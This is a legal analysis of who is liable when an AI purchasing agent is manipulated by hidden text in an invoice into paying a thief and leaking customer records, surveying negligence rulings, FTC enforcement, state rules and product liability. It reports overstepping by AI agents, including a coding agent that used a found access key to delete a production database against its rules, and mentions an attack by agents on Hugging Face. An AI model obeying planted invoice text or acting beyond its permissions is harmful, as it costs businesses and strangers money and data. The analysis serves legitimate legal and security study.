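The builder and the model developer will both say they had no dealings with the customers. Cloudflare, which sells internet security and infrastructure services, made this argument after hackers stole cryptocurrency from users of one of its clients.

Celsius, a cryptocurrency company in bankruptcy proceedings, kept assets on a platform called BadgerDAO. Cloudflare helped secure access to the platform, partly by issuing API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach other programs. According to Celsius, Cloudflare issued keys before verifying the account holder. A hacker obtained one in September 2021, went unnoticed for two months, and then began transferring money. Celsius says it lost more than $50 million.

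Cloudflare replied that it had no contract with Celsius, held none of its data, and had no control over the hackers. It also blamed BadgerDAO for relying on a free service without basic security of its own. In May 2025 Judge Glenn let the case, *Meghji v. Spadafora*, go ahead. He reasoned that a duty may arise when a company takes on security work and is in a unique position to prevent foreseeable harm to a limited group. Cloudflare's carelessness did not have to be the only cause of the loss, and hackers' acts do not break the chain of causation if the risk of hacking was foreseeable.

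The Cloudflare ruling goes further than the others towards making a supplier liable to strangers, but it is also one of the weaker precedents. It comes from a bankruptcy court, and Judge Glenn marked it as not for publication. He cited a trial court's decision against gun manufacturers for the general principle, but an appeals court had later vacated that decision. In the same gun litigation, New York's highest court had required a duty owed specifically to the injured person, however foreseeable the harm. The more recent cases he relied on concerned companies that held the claimants' personal data, whereas Cloudflare held nothing belonging to Celsius.

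Glenn also allowed a claim for gross negligence, which in New York requires something close to reckless disregard for others. He drew on burglar alarm cases, in which a company that fails to wire a skylight is at most careless, but one that has known for weeks that its equipment is failing and tells nobody may be grossly negligent. Celsius alleged that Cloudflare had ignored repeated warnings about the flaw, while Cloudflare said it had fixed it within two days. A builder that learned of a working attack on its agents and did not warn its customers would face a similar allegation.

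### Software companies and the customers of their customers

Accellion sold a program that organisations used to send files too large for email. In December 2020 and January 2021, hackers exploited flaws in it and took personal data from more than 60 organisations, including hospitals, universities, banks and government agencies. The people whose data leaked had given it to those organisations, not to Accellion, so their relationship to Accellion was like that of the distributor's customers to the builder.

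In January 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Accellion, Inc. Data Breach Litigation* (2024), found that a special relationship could exist between a file transfer company and the owners of the files. Following the California Supreme Court, it looked for four features, which fit the builder to different degrees:

- Dependence: the claimant relies on the defendant for protection. People could not secure their own data inside Accellion's software, and the customers could not limit what the purchasing agent did.
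- Control: the defendant has more power over the means of protection. Accellion released repairs within days. The builder can redesign its agent, but the distributor chose to connect the customer records.
- A limited group: the duty must not extend to the whole public. In the invoice case, the group would be people whose data an agent can reach.
- Benefit: the defendant gains from the relationship. Accellion earned its money by moving sensitive files. The builder earns its money from paying invoices and may gain nothing from having customer records within reach.

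Accellion warned that the ruling would expose software companies to unlimited liability. At the hearing, it asked whether Microsoft would owe a duty to everyone whose information passes through its email program, Outlook. The court answered that although anyone may board a bus, the bus company owes its special duty only to people who do. This reasoning restricts who can sue but doesn't cap the number of people who qualify. A popular model may process the data of hundreds of millions of people, so its developer could raise Accellion's objection with more force.

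The model developer's position also depends on where the model runs. If the developer runs it on its own servers, the customer records may have passed through them when the agent read the files, much as people's data passed through Accellion's software. If the builder downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere, the developer never handled the records.

Carelessness would be harder to prove against the developer than against Accellion. One of the flaws in Accellion's program allowed SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent, and a security company had rated the exploited flaws as critical. No developer can prevent all prompt injection. The claimants could more easily compare the builder to Accellion, because the builder could have used a supplier register and restricted permissions. Inside Class Actions reported in *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That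 Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024) that the negligence claim against Accellion survived another motion in October 2024.

A supplier's own promises can also create the link. The consulting company Accenture managed computer systems for Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought in 2016. Hackers took data from Starwood's reservation system for more than four years before Marriott announced the breach in 2018. The breach affected at least 383 million guest records. Guests sued Accenture as well as Marriott, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss their negligence claims under the laws of Maryland, Connecticut and Florida in *In re Marriott International, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020).

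Accenture had allegedly promised Starwood to take reasonable care of the personal information of Starwood's "guests" and "customers", so it could hardly argue that their claims were unforeseeable. The court also reasoned that if guests had no claim, Accenture's promises would not protect them, because Marriott had not sued over those promises. A duty owed directly to guests would give Accenture a reason to take more care. The builder's contract with the distributor could also fail to protect the distributor's customers, since a distributor that has lost only $40,000 may not bother to enforce a promise about their data.

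The claim succeeded on different grounds in each state. Under Maryland law, the guests could not rely on the argument that Accenture had created the risk, because Maryland's highest court had rejected that argument in a suit against a tavern that served a drunk customer who then caused a car crash. The federal court instead found a duty in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices. Under Florida law, it accepted that maintaining careless security could be an act that creates a risk. The argument that connecting strangers' email to payments created the danger works well for the customers in Washington and Oklahoma, but it could fail in Maryland because of the tavern ruling.

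Hackers used a contractor's stolen login to take data on about 50 million people from PowerSchool, which sells schools software that stores pupils' records. The claimants sued PowerSchool's majority owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, which neither made the software nor held the data. They alleged that Bain had pushed PowerSchool to dismiss security staff and move their work overseas. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let the negligence claim proceed in *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC Customer Security Breach* because Bain's own decisions had allegedly created the risk. Bain's purchase agreement stated that neither company controlled the other before the sale closed, but the court did not treat that as decisive at such an early stage.

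An investor that orders a builder to cut its safeguards could face the same claim. The ruling gives plaintiffs less support for a claim against a model developer, because a developer ordinarily has no say in how a builder designs its agent.

Companies that run someone else's software can be defendants too. In 2023 hackers stole data through MOVEit, a file transfer program made by Progress Software. The judge found a plausible claim that the program's "direct users" had failed to take reasonable care of people's data, according to *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025) by Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents the claimants. The case has moved on to the exchange of evidence. The distributor corresponds to these direct users, and it would not escape a claim merely because the flaw was in a product it had bought.

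### When defendants have won

Companies have also won such cases, often because the claimant was too far removed from the company. In *BancFirst v. Dixie Restaurants* (2012), a federal court in Oklahoma applied a no-duty rule and ruled for the defendant. Gwin later found that the same rule did not protect Sonic. Accenture relied on two other decisions. In *Hammond v. The Bank of New York Mellon Corp.* (2010), the bank had lost tapes containing personal data from its institutional clients. A federal court in New York held that the people whose data was on the tapes could not sue, partly because none of them had dealt with the bank directly. In *Willingham v. Global Payments* (2013), a federal court in Georgia dismissed shoppers' claims against a company that processed card payments for shops.

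The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland distinguished both cases because clients had hired those companies to process payments, while Starwood had hired Accenture to protect data. That distinction is a serious problem for the distributor's customers because the distributor bought its agent to process invoices, so the builder can argue that it is like the payment companies. The customers would have to argue, as the banks did in *Sonic*, that the builder's own design created the danger, regardless of what the builder had promised.

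A defendant may also win because it took sensible precautions. In *Demelus v. King Motor Co.* (2009), a Florida appeals court ruled for a car dealership that had kept its cars in a locked lot and the keys in a locked building. The court said the dealership had not created a risk of crime, since the cars were secured. A builder whose agent could pay only accounts in a supplier register could make the same argument, even if a thief found a way around that restriction.

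### Claims for money alone

The economic loss rule often bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, and it can do so even if the company would otherwise owe a duty of care. Courts defend the rule mainly on the grounds that a single mistake can cause financial losses that spread without limit, and that businesses can deal with the risk in their contracts.

*Lawrence v. O and G Industries* (2015) illustrates the first reason. An explosion at a power plant put people out of work, and the Connecticut Supreme Court held that they could not sue the companies responsible for the explosion to recover lost wages. The second reason applies better to the distributor than to its customers, because the distributor could have negotiated over who would bear a wrong payment and the customers could not. A court may well restrict the distributor's $40,000 claim to whatever its contract allows.

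*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) is the best-known decision in favor of claimants. Hackers had stolen the personal and financial data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The lower courts dismissed the employees' case, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived it. The court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on computers connected to the internet must use reasonable care to protect it. It also held that the economic loss rule does not apply when the duty comes from outside a contract.

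States differ considerably:

| State | When a claimant can recover a purely financial loss | What this means for the customers' claim against the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | If the parties have an "intimate nexus", a link nearly as close as a contract | Much stronger if the builder promised the distributor to protect its customers |
| Connecticut | If the claim does not depend on a contract and public policy supports a duty | Stronger if liability would make builders more careful |
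| Florida | The rule covers only product liability, but negligence still requires some link between the parties | Negligence may succeed; a claim that the agent is a defective product would bring the rule back |
| California | If the parties have a special relationship, or the claimant also suffered a non-financial harm | Depends on whether courts extend the Accellion ruling to agents |
| Pennsylvania | If the duty arises outside a contract | *Dittman* helps, but it concerned an employer and not a supplier |

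In California the exception for non-financial harm can be easy to meet. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted time spent dealing with a data breach as a non-economic injury. If two customers each lost $500, one who spent an afternoon on the phone with the bank could therefore avoid the rule, while one who did nothing might not. That distinction is hard to justify in principle, and a higher court may not accept it.

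The courts in Gwin and Glenn did not discuss the economic loss rule, although the claimants in both cases had lost only money. The rulings are therefore weak authority for the view that the rule would not bar the customers' claims in another state.

### Standing, and whose breach caused the fraud

To sue in federal court, a claimant must have standing, which requires a real injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court could remedy. In data-breach cases, injury is usually the hardest part to prove, because many people whose data leaks never suffer fraud. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, accepts either actual identity theft or a substantial and imminent risk of it.

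The 2,000 customers in the invented case have each lost $500, so they meet this requirement. If the attacker had taken the records but never used them, many of the customers might have no case in federal court. They would probably be in state court anyway, where federal standing rules do not apply, because a class action based on state law generally needs more than $5 million at stake to enter federal court and their losses total $1 million. If the same hidden text manipulated the agents of many distributors, a combined claim against the builder could easily exceed $5 million.

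The customers must still show that the particular leak led to the fraud they suffered, but courts apply this requirement leniently early in a case. In the PowerSchool case, the court required only a logical connection, which a claimant can show by alleging that the stolen data was the kind the fraudsters needed. One of Marriott's guests complained of false credit card applications in her name. Accenture objected that such applications require a social security number, which she had never given the hotel. The court allowed her claim anyway because earlier decisions had accepted that thieves can commit fraud with card numbers alone.

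At trial the customers would need better evidence than that, and their number would help. Almost any one of them may have had details stolen in another breach. But if fraudsters took money from all 2,000 within a few weeks, and the customers had only the distributor in common, another source would be unlikely. If only 40 had lost money, at different times over two years, a jury could not so easily trace the losses to the distributor.

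### Few final judgments

Defendants often settle once a court refuses to dismiss a claim, because a trial is expensive and a large class could win a very large sum. Some agree to settle earlier. Accellion and one group of claimants agreed to a nationwide settlement in January 2022, before any ruling on whether the company owed them a duty. The court later appointed different lawyers to lead the combined case, and they decided not to go ahead with the settlement. The first ruling on the negligence claim came in January 2024, three years after the breaches.

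Even *Dittman*, decided by a state's highest court, established only that the employees' claims could proceed. A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its agent will therefore find many rulings that it may owe a duty to strangers, but hardly any verdicts on how much security is enough.

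## What regulators count as reasonable security

Regulators have been more specific than courts about how much security is enough. The main U.S. regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It had brought more than 90 data-security actions by February 2026, according to Freeman and Bowling's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

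In these cases the FTC judges how the company ran its own systems, so the hacker's identity barely matters. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that the company had a special relationship with the victims. Victims can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but the FTC's standard can help them in court. In the Marriott case, for example, a federal court in Maryland found a duty of care in the Act.

### Unfairness as a weighing of costs

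Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices, and in 1994 Congress limited what the FTC may call unfair. A practice qualifies only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone has stolen anything.

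The Third Circuit, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), described this as a cost-benefit analysis that compares the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a breach from p to q, a breach would cost consumers L, and the precaution costs C. Omitting the precaution is hard to defend if (p − q) × L is greater than C. In the earlier example, the customer records made up $1,000 of the distributor's yearly expected loss, and removing the agent's access to them might take an hour's work, so the distributor would fail this test for those records.

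The outcome depends heavily on which practice the FTC challenges. Using an AI agent to pay invoices may have large benefits, but there is almost no benefit in letting it open customer records it doesn't need. The Third Circuit's version of the test compares one level of security with another, which suggests focusing on that unneeded access, and the distributor would probably lose on that question. The customers also could not have avoided the injury, since they may not have known that the agent existed.

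The distributor's own $40,000 loss is a harder case. The FTC protects small businesses as customers. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes the agency's action against Air AI, which allegedly misled entrepreneurs and small companies about what its products could earn them. But the distributor allowed payments of up to $50,000 without approval, so the builder could argue that the distributor might have avoided the loss.

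The FTC seldom shows any calculations. Its complaints usually list the measures the company failed to take and assert that they were cheap and available.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and managed the systems that held their guests' card details. In 2008 and 2009 hackers broke in three times and took card data from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and that the username and password for one hotel's system were both "micros". It also alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points, did too little to restrict outside vendors' access, and failed to look for malware used in an earlier break-in.

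Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business itself is the victim of a crime. The court could think of no authority for this argument and cited section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts against it. That section is also the customers' best answer to a defence of superseding cause.

Wyndham's better argument was that it lacked fair notice. The Constitution requires a law to give people a fair chance of knowing what it forbids, and the FTC had never issued a rule specifying which security measures a hotel company needed. The court held that a civil law on business conduct gives fair notice if a company can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. A company has no right to a law so precise that it leaves no close cases.

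The FTC accused Wyndham of using no firewalls or encryption at all in certain places, rather than weak ones, so this was not a close case. The court added that after the second attack, Wyndham must have known its security might fail the test. The ruling let the FTC's case continue without deciding whether Wyndham had broken the law.

The difference between weak protection and none matters for AI agents. If a builder filtered incoming invoices but missed a malicious one, it could argue that reasonable people disagree about how good a filter must be. Letting the agent pay whoever an invoice names, with no check outside the model, is closer to Wyndham's missing firewalls.

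### LabMD and vague orders

The FTC was less successful against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell its services to LabMD. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

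The FTC charged LabMD with many security failures, including training employees poorly, running unsupported operating systems and giving employees access to data they did not need. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that anyone suffered substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

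In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order. He held that such an order must forbid something specific, because a company that breaks it could face penalties of up to $41,484 per violation or per day. He imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, x. If one expert said that a reasonable programme needs x and an equally qualified expert disagreed, the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right. An order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been upheld.

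*LabMD* is a ruling about remedies, in which Judge Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that careless security can be an unfair practice. He traced the FTC's standard to the ordinary law of negligence, which helps private claimants because it suggests that the FTC and a jury would apply much the same standard. In *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), Debevoise pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders had wording similar to the *LabMD* order, and expected the FTC to tie future orders to the particular failures it had found.

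### Two recent orders

The FTC's case against Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, is the closest to one about a manipulated agent. Nomad ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, using programs that released money automatically when they received a valid message. In June 2022 Nomad added code that made the programs accept invalid messages. Hackers noticed on August 1, and within hours they and their imitators had taken about $186 million. Some returned money, but users still lost more than $100 million.

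The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, charged these omissions among others:

- Nomad mostly tested its code with valid messages, although invalid ones were foreseeable.
- It had no clear process for handling reports of security flaws, no written security plan and too few security staff.
- It had no adequate system for detecting unusual transactions. It learned of the theft from a social media user, and its engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake.
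- It had no "circuit breaker" or "kill switch". An engineer on a plane had to send pieces of code to a colleague by chat, and the money was gone before they could shut the service down.

The FTC also charged Nomad with deception because the company had advertised itself as "security-first" while its engineers were warning executives about the lack of testing.

In December 2025 the FTC proposed an order to settle the case, with public comment open until January 20, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Nomad would have to set up a security programme, submit to outside assessments and return recovered money to users. According to Inside Privacy, the programme must include a way to quickly pause or limit any system that allows irrevocable actions. This requirement is much more specific than the order in *LabMD*, and it would suit an agent that makes payments.

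Like Nomad's code, a purchasing agent moves money in response to messages from strangers. But Nomad had made an ordinary programming error that it could have fixed completely, while no builder can completely fix prompt injection. A builder could therefore defend its model's failure more easily than Nomad could defend its code, but it would have no such excuse for failing to test the agent with hostile invoices, watch for odd payments or provide a way to stop the agent.

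The other order concerns Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools. In December 2021 a hacker used a former employee's login to reach the records of about 10 million students, and went unnoticed for 13 days, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder*. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned Illuminate of numerous vulnerabilities almost two years before the breach. When it announced the case, the FTC said Illuminate had also stored student data in plain text and waited nearly two years to tell some school districts about the breach.

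The FTC's final order, which the law firm Alston & Bird dates to June 5, 2026, requires Illuminate to delete and stop collecting personal data it doesn't need, publish a deletion schedule and run a security programme. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the FTC strengthened the limits on data after EPIC asked it to.

Neither case would have done much to compensate victims. Illuminate paid no monetary penalty, as SC Media reported, and Nomad's users would share only recovered funds. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC told the Senate that a Supreme Court ruling stopped it from using its main route to the courts to win money for consumers in Section 5 cases. Companies face civil penalties mostly for violating a final order. The distributor's customers would therefore still need a private claim or help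 from a state to recover money.

### The usual charges, applied to an agent

The same few charges recur in these cases, and each has a fairly clear equivalent for an AI agent.

| Charge | Equivalent for an agent | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Access beyond what the job needs (LabMD) | Tools or data that the task does not require | The purchasing agent could open the customer records |
| Known flaws left open (Illuminate) | No response to published attacks or a vendor's warning | The builder still let one model read strangers' email and control payments in December 2026 |
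| No tests with bad input (Nomad) | Tests that use only honest documents | Turns on whether the builder tried invoices with hidden text |
| No monitoring (Wyndham, Nomad) | No alert for unusual payments or large transfers of data | Turns on whether anything flagged the new account or the emailed records |
| No quick way to stop (Nomad) | No switch that cuts off the agent's tools | Would matter more if the attacker had sent ten invoices |
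| Poor control of vendors (Wyndham) | A deployer that never asks how the agent treats outside text, or what its supplier can reach | The distributor is at fault if it accepted the builder's settings unread |
| Overstated claims (all except LabMD) | Advertising an agent as safe from prompt injection | Applies only if the builder or the model developer did so |

Excess access is the strongest charge because it doesn't depend on how well a model resists attack. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent was given written safety rules, but it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. No outsider was involved, but the security failure was the same as in the invoice case, because the agent's permissions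 allowed an action that its instructions forbade.

That charge falls mainly on the distributor, which opened the records. The charges about testing and known flaws fall on the builder. The model developer's legal risk comes mostly from its advertising. DiResta summarises a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems that the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under the proposal, a wrong output is not by itself a violation, but a company could be deceiving consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are, even if it discloses the truth deep in its terms of service. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to security, a developer that published its failure rates would face less legal risk than one that promised to "stop" prompt injection.

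### Official guidance as evidence

No US rule prescribes how to secure a purchasing agent against hidden text in an invoice, but official guidance can help prove what a careful company would have done. In 2007, the FTC published a guidebook that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and limits on access, though it did not say that the law required any of them. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit thought the guidebook could still have helped the company foresee that its security might fail the legal test.

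Several documents could do the same for agents:

- David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends limits in ordinary program code, privileges that match the source of the text, and logs.
- Singapore's IMDA published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, decide where a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do.
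- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes indirect prompt injection as a security risk in its 2024 profile for generative AI. Its older catalogue of security controls includes least privilege, which applies to an agent as much as to an employee.

All of these are voluntary for a private company in the United States. They are most useful as evidence where they agree, as they do on restricting access. They give less support to a claim that the builder had to use separate models for reading and planning. A company that followed them would have a decent but incomplete defence, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

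### State and European rules

State law can provide the money that the FTC can't. In California, people can sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, such as social security numbers. The California Consumer Privacy Act originally set damages at $100 to $750 per person per incident, or the actual loss if greater, and the amounts now rise with inflation. At the original rates, 2,000 Californian customers could together claim between $200,000 and $1.5 million without proving that fraudsters had used their records. The Act covers only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, so it might not apply to the distributor.

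Massachusetts is more prescriptive. Its data-security regulation requires any company that holds residents' personal information to have a written security programme, restrict records to people who need them for their jobs, encrypt data sent over public networks, monitor its systems and bind its vendors by contract to protect the data. Giving a purchasing agent access to customer records appears to conflict with the restriction based on job needs, although the regulation refers to people and was written long before AI agents.

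Ohio instead rewards companies whose written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, by giving them a defence against tort claims that their poor security caused a data breach. The distributor could use this defence only if it had followed its programme, and a framework that includes least privilege would count against the distributor.

State attorneys general also negotiate payments. In October 2026, a children's health network and its information technology manager agreed to pay New York and Connecticut $2.7 million for lacking "common" security measures (Law360, *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*). The following month, three states announced a settlement of up to $10 million over a breach that affected 13.3 million people (Law360, *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*). The first deal suggests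 that a builder that runs the agent as a service could have to pay alongside the distributor.

In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. This resembles the American balancing test, but Article 32 directly binds both the company that decides how to use personal data and any company that processes it on that company's behalf. A builder that ran the agent for the distributor could therefore violate Article 32 even if it had no contract with the customers.

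The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU. In October 2025, its Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after hackers stole data on 6.6 million people. Capita took 58 hours after an alert to isolate an infected device, and it had not fixed a weakness in its administrator accounts that tests had repeatedly found. An American regulator would have described these failures as poor monitoring and failure to fix known flaws.

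### Whether the FTC would pursue a manipulated agent

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Brinsa reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that nobody treats a tool as the problem when it carries out an order. He said that AI companies had claimed to lose control of a system, but audit trails showed that it was following its instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

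Five days later an FTC official announced an inquiry into AI laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR, which had investigated security incidents for both companies. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the official said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made the matter more urgent. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

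Ferguson was talking about agents that followed their developers' instructions. Taken literally, his argument about tools also helps a developer whose agent followed an attacker's instructions, because the attacker, not the developer, told the tool to send $40,000.

The builder could also cite Ferguson's position on Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its users the means to post fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a general-purpose tool is not illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. On December 22, 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside. DiResta explains that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it "knew or had reason to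 know" its users would break the law.

But the FTC proposed the Nomad order that same month, also under Ferguson, and Nomad's customers had lost their money to outsiders. The two decisions are consistent because Rytr's tool worked as designed and the fear was that its users would deceive other people with it, whereas Nomad's product failed to protect the people who relied on it. A manipulated purchasing agent fails in the same way as Nomad's product, and by December 2026 its builder had every reason to know that strangers were planting text for agents to read. The FTC's current position therefore probably covers the builder and the distributor, on the basis of its data-security cases rather than Ferguson's remark about tools.

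The model developer has a stronger argument for protection under *Rytr*, because its product has many lawful uses and it doesn't decide what an agent can do in response to an invoice. Most of that argument would no longer apply if the developer also sold the finished agent.

The FTC might not choose to bring such a case. Freeman and Bowling note that Republican commissioners tend to use the unfairness test sparingly, and that Ferguson has disclaimed any role as a "general AI regulator". A deception charge over exaggerated security claims would be the more familiar choice.

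Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* (2026) that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails in the speech creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. One conference remark is weak support for that claim, since it binds nobody. Such logs would still be valuable in the invoice case, because they would show that the order came from an outsider and that the distributor had given the agent access to records it didn't need.

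### Too vague, or too fond of paperwork

The reasonable security standard gives engineers little guidance on design. Tjoflat's two experts could easily have the same argument over whether a purchasing agent needs separate models for reading and planning. A builder might spend heavily on filters and learn only after a loss that the regulator had expected a supplier register. Even the Third Circuit agreed that past settlements, in the form of consent orders, were of little use for working out what the law specifically required, because the companies admit no liability and the terms set requirements for future conduct.

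This objection is fair for expensive design choices, where the evidence on agents is new and experts disagree, but weak for cheap precautions. A distributor can tell without a detailed regulation that software for paying suppliers shouldn't be able to email out its customers' records. More detailed rules would also go out of date. For example, a company could comply with every encryption requirement in Massachusetts and still lose data through an agent that has permission to read it.

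The standard may also reward measures that don't stop an agent from being manipulated. Regulators ask for written plans, staff training and outside assessments, and Ohio's defence depends on a written programme. A distributor could have all of these and still run an agent that pays whoever an invoice names. But documents don't always satisfy the FTC. LabMD had a compliance programme, training, firewalls and a policy against unauthorised software, and the FTC charged it partly because nothing prevented the billing manager's computer from running LimeWire.

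The FTC's recent orders require both specific safeguards and written security plans. Nomad's pause mechanism and Illuminate's duty to delete data limit what an attacker can achieve, while a written plan does so only if someone acts on it. If the FTC brings a case over a manipulated agent, builders would learn more from a charge that text in an invoice could determine whom the agent paid than from a charge that the company had no security plan.

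## When a manipulable agent is a defective product

Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Negligence cases, like the FTC's cases, are about what the company did, such as failing to test the agent with hostile invoices. Because a product liability case is about the agent itself, a builder that tested diligently can still lose if the design was too dangerous, which is why lawyers call this strict liability.

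The customers would also find it easier to establish a duty. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and the car hit another one. The California Supreme Court let the people in the second car sue the manufacturer, although they had bought nothing from it.

But product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and the purchasing agent caused only financial loss. The distributor and its customers probably wouldn't recover much this way in America or Europe. The rules still matter to them, because a negligence claim over careless design relies on much the same evidence. Product liability matters more for agents that control door locks or can delete someone's files.

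### Two tests for a defective design

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, such as one weak bottle in a batch. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. An agent that follows planted text is working as designed, so the main claim is a design defect claim.

Under the older test, from section 402A of the Second Restatement, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Few accounts managers expect invisible text to redirect a payment, so the test seems to favour claimants. However, as warnings about prompt injection spread, buyers expect less of agents, which weakens claims under this test even though the same warnings help claimants prove foreseeability.

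Some courts also decline to apply the consumer expectations test to technical products. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a wheel broke loose in a collision and crushed a driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only where they know from everyday experience how safe a design should be. The inner workings of an AI agent probably fall outside that experience.

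The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A Texas statute similarly requires the claimant to prove that such an alternative was feasible when the product left the maker's control and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

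### The supplier register as an alternative design

The obvious design for the claimants to propose is the one that takes each supplier's bank account from a register instead of the invoice. It would have stopped the $40,000 payment, and it was feasible in December 2026 because it combines ordinary software with a list that most accounts departments already keep.

The register's cost is mainly staff time. If a distributor adds or changes 50 supplier accounts a year, and an employee paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks cost about $333 a year. At the earlier 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a successful attack, the register reduces the expected yearly loss by only $40, because it protects only the $40,000. A rule that stops the agent from emailing customer data outside the company costs almost nothing and reduces the expected yearly loss by $1,000.

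The two rules together are clearly worthwhile, but the builder's lawyer would ask the court to judge them separately. On these numbers, the register would then fail unless the yearly chance of an attack were above about 1 in 120. That calculation somewhat understates the case for the register, which also stops ordinary invoice fraud and repeats checks that careful companies already make. The customers can avoid this argument because they lost money through the leak, so the only alternative design they need is the data rule.

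How much usefulness an agent loses when its plan is fixed in advance depends on what the agent is for. A purchasing agent that mostly handles routine invoices would lose little. A general office assistant, which people buy because it can act on whatever an email says, would lose much more. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court held that a loader with a removable protective frame was not defectively designed. Owners took the frame off to work under low ceilings, and a fixed frame would have made the machine less versatile. The seller of a general assistant could make the same argument against a fixed plan, but it would not be very convincing from the seller of a purchasing agent.

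A claim against the model developer is harder, because no known training method removes the weakness. A claimant might offer a rival's more resistant model as the alternative design, since published tests show large differences between companies. But the claimant would have to show that this developer could have built such a model at the time, and nobody can tell from a test score how the rival made its model more resistant.

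### Whether a warning is enough

Under section 2(c) of the products Restatement, a product can be defective because it lacks reasonable warnings. The agent builder would have to warn buyers about risks that it should foresee and that they might not recognise. If the distributor read in the terms of service that agents make mistakes, it would not learn that an invoice can contain instructions to the agent. A warning such as "Do not connect personal records to this agent" would be much better, because the distributor could act on it.

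The claimant must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Some states presume that the buyer would have heeded it. Even in those states, warning the employee who processes invoices would do little, because people cannot see hidden text. The customers could not act on a warning either, because they do not operate the agent.

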